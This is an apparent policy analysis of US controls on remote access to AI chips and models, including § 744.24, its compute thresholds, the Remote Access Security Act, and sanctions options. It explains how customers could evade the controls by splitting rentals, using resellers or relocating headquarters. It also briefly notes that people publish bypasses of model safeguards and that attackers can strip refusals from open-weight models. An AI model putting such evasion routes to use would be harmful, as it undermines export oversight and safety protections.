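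According to 袁, Anthropic's prospectus says that customers it later found in violation of its rules supplied 5 to 7 percent of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026. On revenue of about $33 billion, that is roughly $1.7 billion to $2.3 billion. 袁 thinks Chinese users account for a good part of it, but the figure covers every kind of violation. Anthropic also banned 11.4 million accounts in the first half of the year. Users appealed 398,000 of the bans and won 42,000 of those appeals, or about 11 percent. One user in China had expected Anthropic to notice his location for more than a year, but he lost his account because its system classified him as under 18.

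### What the checks cost

A citizenship test would be the most intrusive check because Americans would have to prove their citizenship too. Even the present checks collect sensitive data, including face measurements that The Next Web says may count as biometric information under state privacy laws. Anthropic says that it doesn't train models on the images and that its contractor, Persona, holds them. The law firm HSF Kramer presumes that the June order led Anthropic to revise its privacy policy to collect citizenship data. But PPC Land's *Anthropic's new privacy policy adds biometric checks to Claude accounts* dates the revision to June 8, four days before the order.

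The people who sell their faces may be harmed more. Qian warns that criminals can reuse a seller's face and identity document to open fraudulent bank accounts in the seller's name.

Discrimination law complicates any test based on nationality. California's Unruh Civil Rights Act prohibits businesses from discriminating by citizenship or immigration status, except where federal law requires it. An AI company in San Francisco that chose on its own to turn away foreign customers in the state would therefore take a legal risk that it might avoid if a clear federal order required the refusal. If it is unclear whether an order requires the refusal, the company risks violating the order by serving those customers and the Unruh Act by turning them away.

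Foreign staff raise a similar problem for customers. Birthplace isn't the test, and a provider has records for its own employees, although R Street says it can't geofence "a foreign-born engineer" in its own office. The provider's business customers have to determine which of their staff may have access, and HSF Kramer notes that Americans on multinational teams may be unable to share a restricted model with their colleagues. An employer that responded by hiring only citizens could violate 8 U.S.C. § 1324b, the anti-discrimination statute that BIS also uses to define refugees and others as protected persons.

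Regional blocks also affect ordinary research. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) points out that major AI conferences receive many papers from places where the leading providers don't sell access, and that official prices can be too high for students. Some researchers buy from resellers instead and may not get the model they paid for. Qian cites an audit of 17 resellers in which access sold as Gemini 2.5 scored 37 percent on a medical test, compared with almost 84 percent through the official API. A scientist who used that access could unknowingly publish results about the wrong model.

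## Renting computing power

Suppose a company in Shenzhen needs 10,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips to train an AI model. Nvidia, the American company that designs most of the world's advanced AI chips, can't send them to China without a license. But until November 2026, the Shenzhen company could rent the same chips from a Malaysian-owned data center in Johor. Its engineers would log in from Shenzhen, upload their code and data, and train the model on the rented chips.

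The license questions didn't stop this. The chips were subject to the EAR, and sending them to Johor was an export, but the buyer was Malaysian and BIS wasn't enforcing the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have required a license for Malaysia. Nothing controlled then went to Shenzhen, because the customer received no chips or technology, and BIS had taken the view since 2009 that supplying computing capacity is not subject to the EAR. Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* explains that data centers could therefore give remote access to customers in places where the chips themselves would have needed a license.

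A company that rents chips for long enough to train a model can download the finished weights and run them elsewhere. It keeps the model even if the provider closes its account, whereas an API customer would lose access to the model.

### Why a disclosure test can't count chips

In January 2025, BIS chose 10^26 operations as the threshold for controlling model weights. An H100 has a TPP of about 15,800, which means it can do roughly 990 trillion 16-bit operations a second. At 40 percent of that speed, a reasonable figure for a large training run, one chip would take about 8,000 years to reach the threshold, and ten thousand chips would take less than ten months.

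The result of the release test doesn't depend on how many chips a customer uses, because a customer doesn't learn how to design or manufacture an H100 by using one or by using 10,000. BIS couldn't solve this by reading "reveals" more strictly. A stricter test might cover a visiting engineer who photographed a circuit board in a Johor data center, but it still wouldn't cover a customer running programs on every board there.

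A customer who rents chips supplies the program and the data and owns the results, so the provider contributes only machine time. Distillation causes a similar problem, although in that case the provider's model generates the answers the customer collects. To control chip rental, a government has to count chips or operations, or decide who may rent the chips.

### Earlier partial answers

In January 2024 the Commerce Department proposed that American infrastructure-as-a-service (IaaS) providers verify the identity of their foreign customers, much as banks do, and report those who paid to train large models that could be useful in cyberattacks. The department relied on IEEPA, an emergency-powers statute, so it didn't have to call renting an export. The proposal contained no general license requirement and would mainly have given the government information about who was renting. It applied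 only to American providers and the foreign resellers of their services, so it wouldn't have covered a Malaysian company renting out its own chips in Johor.

BIS went somewhat further in May 2025, when it warned that training AI models for some foreign customers could require a license. A company selling chips to a cloud provider might need one if it knew that the provider would train a model for a customer headquartered in China and that the model would be used for military intelligence or weapons of mass destruction. The second condition made the warning fairly weak, because training a general-purpose chatbot does not give a laboratory's suppliers that knowledge, even if an army later uses the chatbot.

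A third measure concerned Chinese companies that buy chips through subsidiaries abroad. In its *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (May 31, 2026), the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) confirmed that exporters need a license to supply advanced chips to any company headquartered in China, or with an ultimate parent there, wherever the company is located. The requirement dated from November 2023, but the AI Diffusion Rule had moved the part covering the most powerful chips into a provision that BIS later said it wouldn't fully enforce, so exporters had asked whether that part still applied.

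The guidance covered buying chips but not renting them. A Singapore subsidiary of the Shenzhen company couldn't buy an H100 unless someone got a license, but it could rent 10,000 from a company in Malaysia. BIS also told "bona fide" data center operators that the guidance didn't require them to stop using or servicing chips they already had, "until further notice from BIS".

### How much Chinese companies rent

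Nobody has published a reliable total for Chinese AI companies' overseas rentals of Nvidia chips. In August 2026, a US agency was still working out how the companies legally rent the chips, after Moonshot's Kimi K3 model drew attention to the practice (Stanciuc, *US reviews China's remote access to Nvidia chips*, 2026). BIS gave no figure for these rentals when it announced its remote-access rule three months later (EconoTimes, *U.S. Rule Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing Abroad*, 2026).

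The best-known supplier is Megaspeed, a Singapore company. TechSpot's *US closes the AI chip loophole that let China rent Nvidia hardware* reports that Megaspeed and similar firms filled Southeast Asian data centers with billions of dollars' worth of Nvidia chips and sold the computing power to large Chinese technology companies. Megaspeed's deals with Nvidia reportedly came to $12 billion, and some of the chips may have ended up in China itself, according to CyberScoop's *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (2026). The Commerce Department put Megaspeed and six other Southeast Asian entities on the Entity List in November, according to Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial*.

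The research firm SemiAnalysis counted $12.58 billion of AI cloud business that companies delayed or canceled in roughly the first two weeks after the rule, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026). At an assumed price of $2 an hour for each H100, that money would rent about 240,000 chips for three years. However, some of this business may have been unrelated to Chinese customers, and some may still go ahead.

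*No Red Flags*, also from SemiAnalysis (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026), reports that more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips ended up in China, perhaps a million chips if they were all H100s. The figure counts chips that were physically moved into the country, so it isn't evidence about renting. A control on renting wouldn't affect these chips, and a laboratory that can get smuggled chips has less need to rent.

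Rhodium Group projects that American computing power in 2027 will be seven times what Chinese companies can use if the United States takes a transactional approach to China, and 12 times if Washington instead enforces controls on remote access and smuggling and withdraws licenses for Nvidia's H200 chips. Assuming the American total is about the same in both scenarios, Chinese companies would have roughly 40 percent less computing power under strict enforcement. It isn't clear how much of that loss would come from limits on renting. The evidence shows that renting is a business worth billions of dollars, but not what share of Chinese models depend on it.

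### What § 744.24 requires

The remote-access rule took effect on November 19, 2026, without a prior public comment period. Its main provision on renting is a new section of the EAR, § 744.24.

Under the section, the license is still for moving the chips or changing their use. The remote customer matters only because serving that customer is the end use that triggers the requirement. If a supplier sends chips to Johor for the Shenzhen company to use, the license is for the shipment to Johor. The section doesn't make renting an export, although AIAIAI.FYI describes it that way. BIS therefore didn't need to rewrite the definition of export or withdraw its cloud opinions.

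The requirement depends on the supplier's "knowledge" that the data center will provide significant computing power to companies whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in Macau or a D:5 country. A supplier therefore takes a risk if it ignores a buyer's business plan that depends on Chinese customers. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) also expects data centers and chip exporters to investigate the "direct or indirect ownership or control" of their customers.

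BIS applies the section to data centers "wherever located", so an operator in Norway needs to be as careful as one in Johor. The restriction depends on where the customer is headquartered, although CyberScoop describes it as a restriction on data centers in countries under US arms embargoes.

Access is "significant" if it exceeds 12,000,000 aggregate TPP, the combined TPP of all the relevant chips. An operator can't avoid the limit by splitting a cluster between two buildings and counting each separately. According to Morrison Foerster, the limit also applies across "linked data centers", which are separate sites networked so that they can pool machines, share work and copy data as if they were one facility.

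It is less clear whether chips supplied to several customers are added together, because BIS's explanation refers in one place to supplying "an entity" and in another to supplying "companies". Ten unrelated Chinese firms with 100 H100s each would be under the limit separately but over it together. Morrison Foerster lists the threshold and the method of adding up chips among the subjects companies should consider commenting on. Comments are due to BIS by January 19, 2027.

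The section also applies to chips that are already abroad. Suppose the operator in Johor bought 8,000 H100s in 2025 and rents 500 of them, a total of 7.9 million TPP, to the Shenzhen company. In December 2026, the customer asks for 300 more, which would bring the total to 12.64 million. The operator needs a license before it agrees, even though no chips will move. BIS can require this because a change of end use counts as an in-country transfer. The requirement applies whether the operator took part in the original export or bought the chips secondhand.

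This is the closest the rule comes to controlling access directly, since a Malaysian company may need US permission to expand a customer's account. § 744.24 specifically covers a switch from a permitted end use to supplying Chinese-headquartered customers above the threshold. Without that provision, the operator would have a decent argument under the general definition that its chips' end use is still renting and has not changed.

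Companies also can't escape the section by building the chips into foreign-made equipment. The EAR usually exempt foreign products that contain only a small share of controlled American content, but Morrison Foerster notes that this exemption isn't available if anyone in the supply chain knows the equipment is going to a prohibited use. In that case, a server assembled in Malaysia is covered if it contains one of the controlled chips.

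### Recommender systems and existing customers

BIS exempts commercial recommender systems, which choose what to show users of a shopping site or social network. The customer must use the access only for that purpose, and reporting requirements apply, according to EconoTimes' *China Warns of Countermeasures Over U.S. Data-Center Chip Rule* (2026). BIS reasons that these systems don't pose the same threat to national security.

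The exemption probably protects much harmless business, but it is hard to police because chips used to recommend videos can also train a language model. An operator that wants to use the exemption will have to find out what its customer is running, or at least get a promise it has good reason to believe.

A separate provision requires data centers that were already supplying Chinese-headquartered customers above the threshold to get a license within 90 days, by February 17, 2027, or "face future export restrictions". If such an operator buys no more chips and keeps the same customers, it is hard to identify an export or transfer for the license to authorize. The threat suggests that BIS is relying on operators' need for new chips at least as much as on its power over the chips they already have. An operator that expects to need new chips will probably comply, but one that intends to run its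 current chips until they wear out has less reason to.

Morrison Foerster calls BIS's assertions about the legal status of these earlier arrangements "significant but contestable". The operators have fair grounds to contest them, because the 2009 cloud opinion had stood for 17 years, and less than six months before making these assertions BIS had told bona fide operators that they could continue for the time being, although it had expressly said that this might change.

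### What 12,000,000 TPP can do

Each H100 has a TPP of 15,800, so about 760 of them reach the limit. As chips become more powerful, customers will need fewer to reach it.

Chips with a combined 12,000,000 TPP can do 7.5 × 10^17 16-bit operations a second, or 3 × 10^17 at 40 percent utilization. At the lower rate, they would need 3.3 × 10^8 seconds, or about ten and a half years, to reach 10^26 operations. They would need a little over five years with 8-bit operations, which some developers use for much of their training.

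In one year, the 760 chips could do about 10^25 operations. That is about a fifth of what it took to train the most advanced models of January 2025, and companies have built much more powerful models since then. The threshold seems low enough to cover anyone who wants to train a leading model from scratch on rented chips, because they will have to go far above it.

The limit leaves room for a lot of smaller work. A common rule of thumb is that training takes about six operations per parameter per token of text. Training an existing model with 70 billion parameters on another billion tokens would take about 4.2 × 10^20 operations, which 760 H100s could finish in under half an hour. A Chinese company could download an open-weight model and train it on answers from Claude or GPT without coming close to the limit.

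Running a model takes much less computing power than training one. A model typically does about two operations per token for each parameter it uses. The chips often wait for data from memory, so they may run at only 10 percent of full speed. At that speed, the 760 chips could run a model that uses 100 billion parameters per token and produce about 375,000 tokens a second, or 32 billion a day. A day's output is enough for more than 40 million 500-word answers, or for about 3,200 agents that each use 10 million tokens on a long task.

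BIS says it wants to restrict computing power that could train *or run* advanced models, and it mentions weapons development and cyber-espionage as possible uses. Running 3,200 long agent tasks a day would be a serious capability for espionage. So the limit seems well chosen if the main worry is that Chinese laboratories will train the next leading model abroad, but much too high if the main worry is what someone could do with an existing model.

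The limit also applies to speed rather than total work, so a customer can accumulate a great deal of computing power over time without exceeding it. A customer that rents 700 chips for ten weeks gets as many operations as one that rents 7,000 for one week, but only the second exceeds the limit. The practical case for limiting speed is that an operator can easily see how many chips it has assigned to a customer, and that large training runs need many chips at once.

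### Data centers in the United States

If the Shenzhen company rents its 10,000 H100s in Virginia, § 744.24 doesn't appear to apply. Nobody exports or reexports the chips, and an in-country transfer can occur only within a foreign country. The 90-day provision refers to "any data center", but future export restrictions would have little effect on a site that buys its chips domestically.

This result is odd because the customer gets the same computing power it would have got in Johor. It arises because the control applies to the movement of chips instead of their use. The government could argue that chips in Virginia are less of a concern because American officials can inspect the site and order the operator to stop. That argument is reasonable, but supervision doesn't help once the customer has finished training and downloaded the weights. Closing the gap would require a control on access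 itself, such as the one in the Remote Access Security Act.

Some officials might even prefer Chinese customers to use American data centers. In Rhodium Group's transactional scenario, the US government channels Chinese demand through the largest American cloud companies. Because these companies are headquartered in the United States, their overseas sites are exempt from the new license requirement for Malaysia and four other countries, as long as the exporter files monthly reports. The sites are not exempt from § 744.24.

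### Splitting the work and hiding the customer

The Shenzhen company could also rent 700 chips from each of ten operators. None of the operators would exceed the limit, and they might not know about each other. With perfect coordination, the 7,000 H100s could do 10^26 operations in about 14 months.

Perfect coordination is unlikely, because chips that train one model together must exchange large amounts of data, which is slower between sites than within a room. If the customer connected the sites closely enough to overcome this, BIS might consider them linked data centers. Running a finished model is far easier to divide, since each site can serve different users independently. According to AIAIAI.FYI, SemiAnalysis thinks Chinese laboratories may respond to the rule by training models at home and running them overseas, which would fit these incentives.

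A reseller can hide who is using rented chips, just as it can hide the user of a Claude account. A Singaporean reseller, for example, can rent 2,000 chips in Johor and pass them on to the Shenzhen company. But customers who rent this many chips are much easier to investigate than API users. At $2 an hour each, 760 H100s cost about $13 million a year, so an operator will have only a few such customers and can insist on meeting them, seeing their financial accounts and learning what the chips are for.

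The company that sells the chips has a harder job, because it must judge what the operator will do after the sale. If the operator was not planning to serve Chinese customers at the time of the sale, the seller probably lacked the necessary knowledge, and responsibility shifts to the operator if it later signs one. The operator may have no staff or property in the United States, but BIS can still refuse it new chips or put it on the Entity List. BIS also says it will consider import restrictions and other measures against countries that tolerate evasion, which gives foreign governments a reason to check operators.

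A Chinese laboratory can avoid § 744.24 by moving its headquarters to Singapore, provided no Chinese company owns it, even if most of its researchers remain in Shenzhen. The section also doesn't cover a Chinese citizen who rents chips for a Singaporean employer.

### API use of the same chips

Suppose a Singaporean provider runs an open-weight model on 2,000 H100s, and a Chinese company sends enough prompts to keep 800 of them busy. The Chinese company is using the computing power of 800 H100s, even though the provider hasn't rented chips to anyone.

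BIS refers to "direct or indirect access" to computing power and to supplying it "to or for" a company, and a government lawyer could argue that both phrases cover a customer's prompts. The provider could answer that the customer can't choose which program runs and isn't assigned particular chips. The provider's reading of "access to computing power" seems more natural, but it is far from certain. A provider with one very large Chinese customer would be wise to ask BIS.

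Even on the broad reading, the section would reach very few API users, because on the assumptions above a customer would have to use more than 32 billion tokens a day. The largest distillation campaign that Anthropic has reported, which it attributes to Alibaba, involved about 151 million exchanges between May and July 2026. At 5,000 tokens per exchange, that is roughly 8 billion tokens a day. Even if a single data center had handled all of them, the campaign would have reached only about a quarter of the threshold.

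### Arguments over the rule

China objected the day after BIS released the rule. Its Commerce Ministry warned of unspecified countermeasures if the United States acted unilaterally, and a Foreign Ministry spokesperson said China would "do what is necessary" to protect its rights, EconoTimes reported.

The Bureau of Industry and Security calls the control a "logical extension" of existing ones, and in its press release describes it as "aligning" the treatment of remote access with that of physical shipments. Suppliers already needed a license to send advanced chips to a Chinese-headquartered company anywhere in the world, and it made little sense to let the same company rent those chips without one. This is a strong argument if the chip controls are justified in the first place, but it doesn't answer people who think they aren't.

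The best-known of those people is Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, who has argued that American companies should compete abroad because that helps them hold off Chinese rivals. According to Rhodium Group, he and other technology figures make a related argument that tighter controls speed up China's efforts to make its own chips and waste a chance to keep China dependent on American ones. Nvidia stands to lose sales under tighter controls, which is a reason for some caution but doesn't make the argument wrong.

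Supporters of strict controls, including Anthropic, reply that AI may soon do much of the work of improving AI. If so, a lead in computing power over the next few years could matter far more than China's position in 2030. They also argue that the United States can reasonably slow its own development for safety only if China slows down too.

Rhodium Group's projections for 2030 are useful here. They compare American computing power with the amount available to Chinese companies:

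| US policy | China's chip production expands slowly | China's chip production expands quickly |
|---|---|---|
| Transactional | 5 times as much | 3 times as much |
| Strict enforcement | 17 times as much | 5 times as much |

Strict enforcement leaves the United States further ahead in either column. But critics like Huang argue that US policy affects how fast Chinese production grows. If strict enforcement caused the fast expansion, the fair comparison would be between strict enforcement with fast expansion and a transactional policy with slow expansion. The United States would have a five-to-one lead in both cases, so the restrictions would have gained it nothing by 2030. The dispute depends largely on how much the controls speed up China's efforts to build its own industry, and on how much the years before 2030 matter. Beijing has long been trying to become self-sufficient in chips, so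 the controls can hardly be the main cause of those efforts, though they may well add urgency.

It is also unclear how firmly the government will apply the rule. BIS will review license applications case by case, without a presumption of denial, so it could approve many of them. BIS also said, unusually, that the Treasury Department and the National Security Council had written the rule and directed BIS to issue it (Stan, 2026, *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*). According to TechSpot, Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, a former State Department official, told The Wall Street Journal that the Commerce Department, which handles the applications through BIS, had resisted the rule "to the bitter end".

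## Laws that would control access directly

In June 2026 Commerce treated access to a model as an export, and in November BIS attached a license requirement to chips because of who might use them remotely (§ 744.24). Both measures had to fit a law about moving items and revealing information. Congress or the president could instead regulate remote use itself, or examine models before anyone gets to use them. The main designs differ in what they regulate and whom they burden:

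| Design | Event it regulates | Who must comply | Delivery routes it would add | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remote Access Security Act | A foreign person's use of an item over a network | Providers and, in principle, users | API requests, agents and rented chips | Finding out which users are foreign persons |
| Control-list entry for capable models | Export or release of a listed model | Anyone who holds the weights | Handing over weights | Testing and classifying each new model |
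| Service ban under IEEPA | Supplying a service to a named country or party | Americans and American companies | API requests, agents and rented chips | Screening customers, and lost trade with the target |
| Review before release | The launch of a capable model | Nobody, while it remains voluntary | None in particular, since it comes before any delivery | Up to 30 days' delay |

### The Remote Access Security Act

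The House passed the Remote Access Security Act (H.R. 2683) by 369 votes to 22 on January 12, 2026. The bill would add remote access to the activities that ECRA lets Commerce control, alongside exports, reexports and in-country transfers. No one would need a license under the bill until BIS imposed a requirement, so whether it cut off foreign adversaries would depend on how BIS used the power. FDD Action's *H.R. 2683 / S. 3519, Remote Access Security Act* (2026), an endorsement by an advocacy group, gives the impression that the bill alone would cut them off.

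The scope of the power would depend mostly on the one-sentence definition of remote access, which appears with the House debate in Congressional Record's *Remote Access Security Act* (2026). The definition would cover a foreign person's access to an item under US jurisdiction, through a network connection, from somewhere other than the item's location. The access would have to be purposeful, knowing, reckless or negligent, and the Secretary of Commerce would have to determine that use of the item could pose a serious risk to national security or foreign policy.

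The bill could cover an API request to a model that isn't on the control list, because BIS also has jurisdiction over unlisted items, known as EAR99. An unlisted model on a server in Virginia would qualify as long as its weights are unpublished.

Some supporters seem to have intended something narrower. Michael Baumgartner, a Republican from Washington State, told the House that the bill would extend existing controls on "controlled U.S. technology" to remote access. That principle makes sense for advanced chips, but it doesn't justify restricting API access to a model whose weights the developer could legally email to the same customer. But the bill doesn't require BIS to control a model's export before controlling access to it.

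Under this bill, a provider would struggle to win the argument, in line with BIS's 2014 cloud opinion, that an API customer has access to a service and not to the model behind it. The bill expressly mentions cloud computing services, and its test is whether "use of the item" is risky, which matters because sending prompts to a model is the normal way to use it.

In the text the House passed, "foreign person" is not limited to particular countries, so it covers Canadians as well as Chinese citizens. Baumgartner told the House that it meant people from China (including Hong Kong and Macau), Russia, Iran and North Korea, and FDD Action describes the bill in similar terms. They may have been thinking of an earlier draft. A court would probably give the text more weight than Baumgartner's speech.

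Under the bill, the user's location matters only in relation to the item's. The bill would treat the woman in Toronto and the Canadian in Ohio alike because both are foreign persons who reach a server in Virginia over a network. The definition would not cover an American in Toronto or a foreign engineer at a keyboard beside the server, although the engineer might still receive a release if she read the source code.

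The definition also has a gap that § 744.24 avoids. A company incorporated in Delaware is not a foreign person, even if a Shenzhen company owns all of it. If the subsidiary's American staff rented 10,000 chips in Virginia, trained a model and emailed the weights to Shenzhen, the renting would arguably not be remote access by a foreign person. Sending the weights would be an export, but it ordinarily wouldn't need a license. The government could reply that the parent was using the chips through its subsidiary. BIS would do better to write a rule about parent companies, as it did in November, but the bill might not give it the power to apply such a rule to American subsidiaries.

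The words about state of mind are harder to apply because they appear to describe the person who gains access, not the provider. Someone in Brazil who uses a tutoring app with no reason to know which model runs it is not negligent, so there may be no remote access. A distiller with a stolen credit card acts on purpose, so there is remote access even if the provider took every reasonable precaution. Whether remote access occurs therefore depends on the user's state of mind, which the provider usually can't see. The bill keeps the existing standard for criminal liability, which requires a willful violation.

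### The Secretary's finding

Because the definition is so broad, most of the bill's limits would come from the requirement that the Secretary find a serious risk. The law firm Baker McKenzie infers from this requirement that the bill might not affect every online software and computing service. That is right, but "could pose" is a low standard, and "foreign policy" is a broad category. The finding also concerns the item, not the user, so one finding about Claude Fable 5 could support a control on every foreign customer.

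The bill doesn't require the Secretary to publish the finding or hear from the company. Commerce would have to keep two congressional committees informed about planned regulations, including the risk they address and their economic effect, but wouldn't need their approval. An "is-informed" letter to one company is arguably not a regulation, so Commerce might not have to tell the committees about it beforehand.

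H.R. 2683 would have given the June order a much stronger legal basis, but only if BIS also changed its rules. The military-intelligence provision that Lutnick cited covers exports, reexports and in-country transfers, and BIS would have to amend it to add remote access. The bill also leaves § 4817 of ECRA, the other authority Lutnick cited, unchanged. But BIS could write a new rule under the bill's general power and bring it into force the same day, as it did with the chip rule in November.

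Both customers and providers could face penalties. The bill refers to accessing items remotely "including the provision thereof", and a violator could lose the right to access items remotely or to provide that access. In practice, BIS would probably put the license requirement on providers, since it has little power over foreign users who ignore it. Providers would then need to check identities more widely, since most now do so only for suspicious accounts and sensitive uses.

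The bill would close some of the November rule's gaps on rented chips. The Shenzhen company could need a license to rent chips in Virginia, and BIS could limit total computing work over a year instead of the number of chips in use at once. Nearly all the House debate was about chips and cloud computing. Members hardly discussed API access to finished models, though the same sentence of the bill would let Commerce control that too.

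### The Senate and the defense bill

Senators David McCormick, a Pennsylvania Republican, and Ron Wyden, an Oregon Democrat, lead the Senate version, S. 3519. When the House passed its bill, Baker McKenzie thought the Senate was unlikely to give it floor time but might approve it by unanimous consent. *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* (Tang, 2026) reported in mid-November that the bill had passed the House and that senators were considering several other chip proposals.

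Some of those proposals then moved quickly. According to The Business Times' *New export controls put on fast track after Jensen Huang hearing* (2026), lawmakers supported them because of bipartisan criticism of Nvidia co-founder Jensen Huang and doubts about whether Nvidia's leadership had complied with export controls. The Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) released the negotiated text of the annual defense bill on December 8, before final votes in the House and Senate.

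The package includes Senator Jim Banks's Overwatch Act, according to WBIW's *Banks secures inclusion of his Overwatch Act in NDAA* (2026). The act would keep the ban on sending the most advanced AI chips to countries of concern in place for at least 18 months. Before licensing exports of less advanced AI chips, Commerce would have to certify to Congress that the exports won't "facilitate remote access by unauthorized parties". Much like § 744.24, this would restrict chip shipments but would not require a license for access. It would also accomplish little unless another rule specified who is unauthorized.

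Faisal (2026), in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*, names three export-control bills in the package, and the Remote Access Security Act isn't one of them. He reports that the Overwatch Act has language, backed by McCormick, aimed at Chinese companies' remote use of chips in overseas data centers. He may mean only the certification, or something closer to McCormick's own bill. Either way, he is describing limits on the use of chips, which gives no reason to think that Congress was about to authorize controls on API access to models.

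The Cloud Security Act, a milder bill that appeared in June, would let cloud companies voluntarily tell Commerce when they suspect misuse by foreign adversaries, according to IANS's *US Cloud Bill Targets China AI Loophole* (2026). It would burden honest customers very little, and it could alert officials to a customer who splits a large order among several operators. But a provider that earns millions of dollars a year from a suspicious customer would have little incentive to report it.

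### A control-list entry for capable models

As Mayer Brown suggests, BIS could also add models above a stated level of capability to the temporary 0Y521 series. The "Y" is replaced by a letter for the type of item, so BIS would have to decide whether weights are software (0D521) or technology (0E521). In January 2020, it used 0D521 for certain software that trains neural networks to find objects in satellite and aerial images, and required a license for every destination except Canada. If BIS treated a model the same way, a developer could send its weights to Canada, or give them to a Canadian employee in the United States, without a license.

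A 0Y521 classification normally lasts one year. BIS can extend it for two more years if the government has proposed the control to the relevant group of allied countries. Any further extension requires a specific finding by a senior official. An expiry date is especially useful for AI because an exceptional model may become ordinary within a year.

The Harvard Law Review essay considers a list entry as a way around the dispute over whether access is an export. An entry wouldn't settle that dispute, because it specifies which items are controlled, not what counts as an export. It would affect API users only if combined with something like the Remote Access Security Act. Together, the two would work better than either alone, because the entry would limit the bill's power to models that meet a published test.

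The test would be difficult to write. BIS's abandoned entry for weights, 4E091, used the amount of training computation, which a developer can calculate before training begins. But computation is only a proxy for danger, and a small model trained on a larger one's answers could be more dangerous than its own training total suggests. A direct test might measure whether the model can break into a particular simulated network without help, but the result would depend on which tools the testers gave the model, how many attempts they allowed and how much they spent.

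Safeguards complicate this further. If BIS tested the model behind Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 without its safeguards, both versions would need a license, and Anthropic would gain nothing under the rule by protecting Fable 5. If BIS tested each version as customers receive it, Fable 5 might pass and then fail the same day, after someone published a way around its safeguards. As a compromise, BIS could list the underlying model and create a License Exception for versions whose safeguards meet a stated standard. BIS could then suspend the exception after a serious bypass, which would be more predictable than sending a new letter.

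### Sanctions law

Once the president has declared an emergency over a threat from abroad, the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA) lets the government regulate transactions involving property in which a foreign country or national has an interest. The act hardly uses the word "export," and the government doesn't have to show that an item moved or that anyone learned how it works.

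Treasury has already used this power for software services. In June 2024 it prohibited Americans from supplying anyone located in Russia with certain cloud-based services for business-management software and for design and manufacturing software. A similar order could restrict API access, agents or rented chips based on the customer's location.

Treasury can also put a particular Chinese laboratory on its main sanctions list. Americans generally couldn't then sell that laboratory API access, whereas BIS's Entity List covers only items. The sanctions would also apply to any company at least 50 percent owned, directly or indirectly, by listed parties, so a wholly owned subsidiary in Singapore couldn't buy access instead. This seems a good way to deal with a known distiller, but it is severe, because a full listing also freezes the company's American property and stops most of its other business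 with Americans. Listing a company as large as Alibaba would affect trade far more than it would affect AI.

IEEPA's exemption for "informational materials", which Congress added in 1988, is the main legal obstacle. Treasury has long read it to cover only material that already exists, not material made for a customer. A model writes its answer after the customer asks, so on that reading the exemption would not cover most answers. But courts may read it more broadly. In 2020 two federal district judges blocked parts of the first Trump administration's ban on TikTok, partly because of this exemption. The government argued that it was regulating business transactions, not videos, but the judges found that the ban would restrict the videos anyway.

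The TikTok case is a closer match for chatbots than for rented chips or agents. People use a chatbot largely to get text, so banning the service would cut off that text. Renting chips is much more like renting a machine. An agent that breaks into a network does something other than provide information, even if it writes a report afterwards. IEEPA therefore looks fairly secure as a basis for controlling rented chips, less secure for agents, and doubtful for ordinary conversation.

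The president would also need a suitable emergency. Executive Order 13873 declared one over foreign adversaries' exploitation of weaknesses in American information technology, but Harvard Law Review concludes that the order is a poor fit because it was designed for imports and leaves agencies to decide which countries or persons are adversaries. A new emergency declaration could cover exports, but a ban on customers in Canada would still be hard to justify.

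### Review before release

Executive Order 14409 of June 2 sets up a voluntary review in which officials have up to 30 days to examine an advanced model for cybersecurity and other national-security risks before its public release. The order also calls for benchmarks to identify "covered frontier models", according to HSF Kramer. Officials had not published the procedures or definitions by late June.

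This kind of review doesn't require identifying the users. If testers discover a dangerous ability, the developer can fix the problem for everyone before launch. That makes the review suitable for dangers like cyberattacks, which both Americans and foreigners can carry out. It is much less useful against distillation or the spread of computing power, because those problems depend on who the customer is and what they do over several months.

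A review also can't find every weakness, because millions of users will try things that a small team didn't think of in 30 days. The government had previewed Fable 5, yet Commerce restricted it three days after launch. A sensible system would therefore need a procedure for what happens after release, including who can suspend a model, on what evidence and for how long. Executive Order 14409 doesn't appear to provide one, and Commerce used export law instead.

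Kessler's warning to Congress in July already made the review look less voluntary than the order says it is. Swift reported that he also described the June restrictions as a step toward objective, government-wide standards for reviewing models. That description is generous, because the restrictions came before the standards.

The companies later made further commitments in a voluntary accord with President Trump, signed on September 29, according to the law firm Arnold & Porter. Reuters reported in December that six companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, had agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year. Minimum standards for their internal controls were due by January 31, 2027. Auditors could check whether a company follows its own rules on access, but these commitments don't require a license for foreign users.

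### The objection from breadth

Critics of a general access power can point out that almost any online program counts as an "item." The Remote Access Security Act would let a Secretary restrict foreign use of a translation service or a design program after a single finding of risk. The Act also lacks an equivalent of IEEPA's exemption for informational materials.

Supporters can reply that ECRA already gives Commerce very broad power over exports, yet BIS still lets companies send most items to most countries without a license. They can also say that Congress can't predict which service will matter in five years. These are reasonable arguments for flexible wording, but the June order weakens them, because Commerce used a narrow provision on military intelligence to restrict access for nearly every foreigner in the world. Congress could keep the flexibility and still require a published finding,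 a short time limit on emergency orders and an independent review. Commerce could still act at short notice, but it would have to explain itself soon afterwards.

### Lost customers and open-weight models

An access control also gives foreign customers a reason to stop depending on American models. HSF Kramer says the June shutdown raises real concerns about whether businesses abroad should rely on American AI tools they may suddenly lose access to. Five senators raised a similar worry in August.

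Open-weight models are the obvious alternative, because nobody can switch off a copy that a customer has already downloaded. They may be slightly worse, but a bank in Frankfurt might reasonably accept that for its fraud department if the better model could become unavailable for 18 days.

The change would also make misuse harder to detect. A company that hosts a model can screen requests, keep records and close accounts. If an attacker runs an open-weight model on his own chips, no provider sees his requests, and he can train the refusals out of the model. An access control that moved attackers from Claude to a downloaded model would therefore remove some protection.

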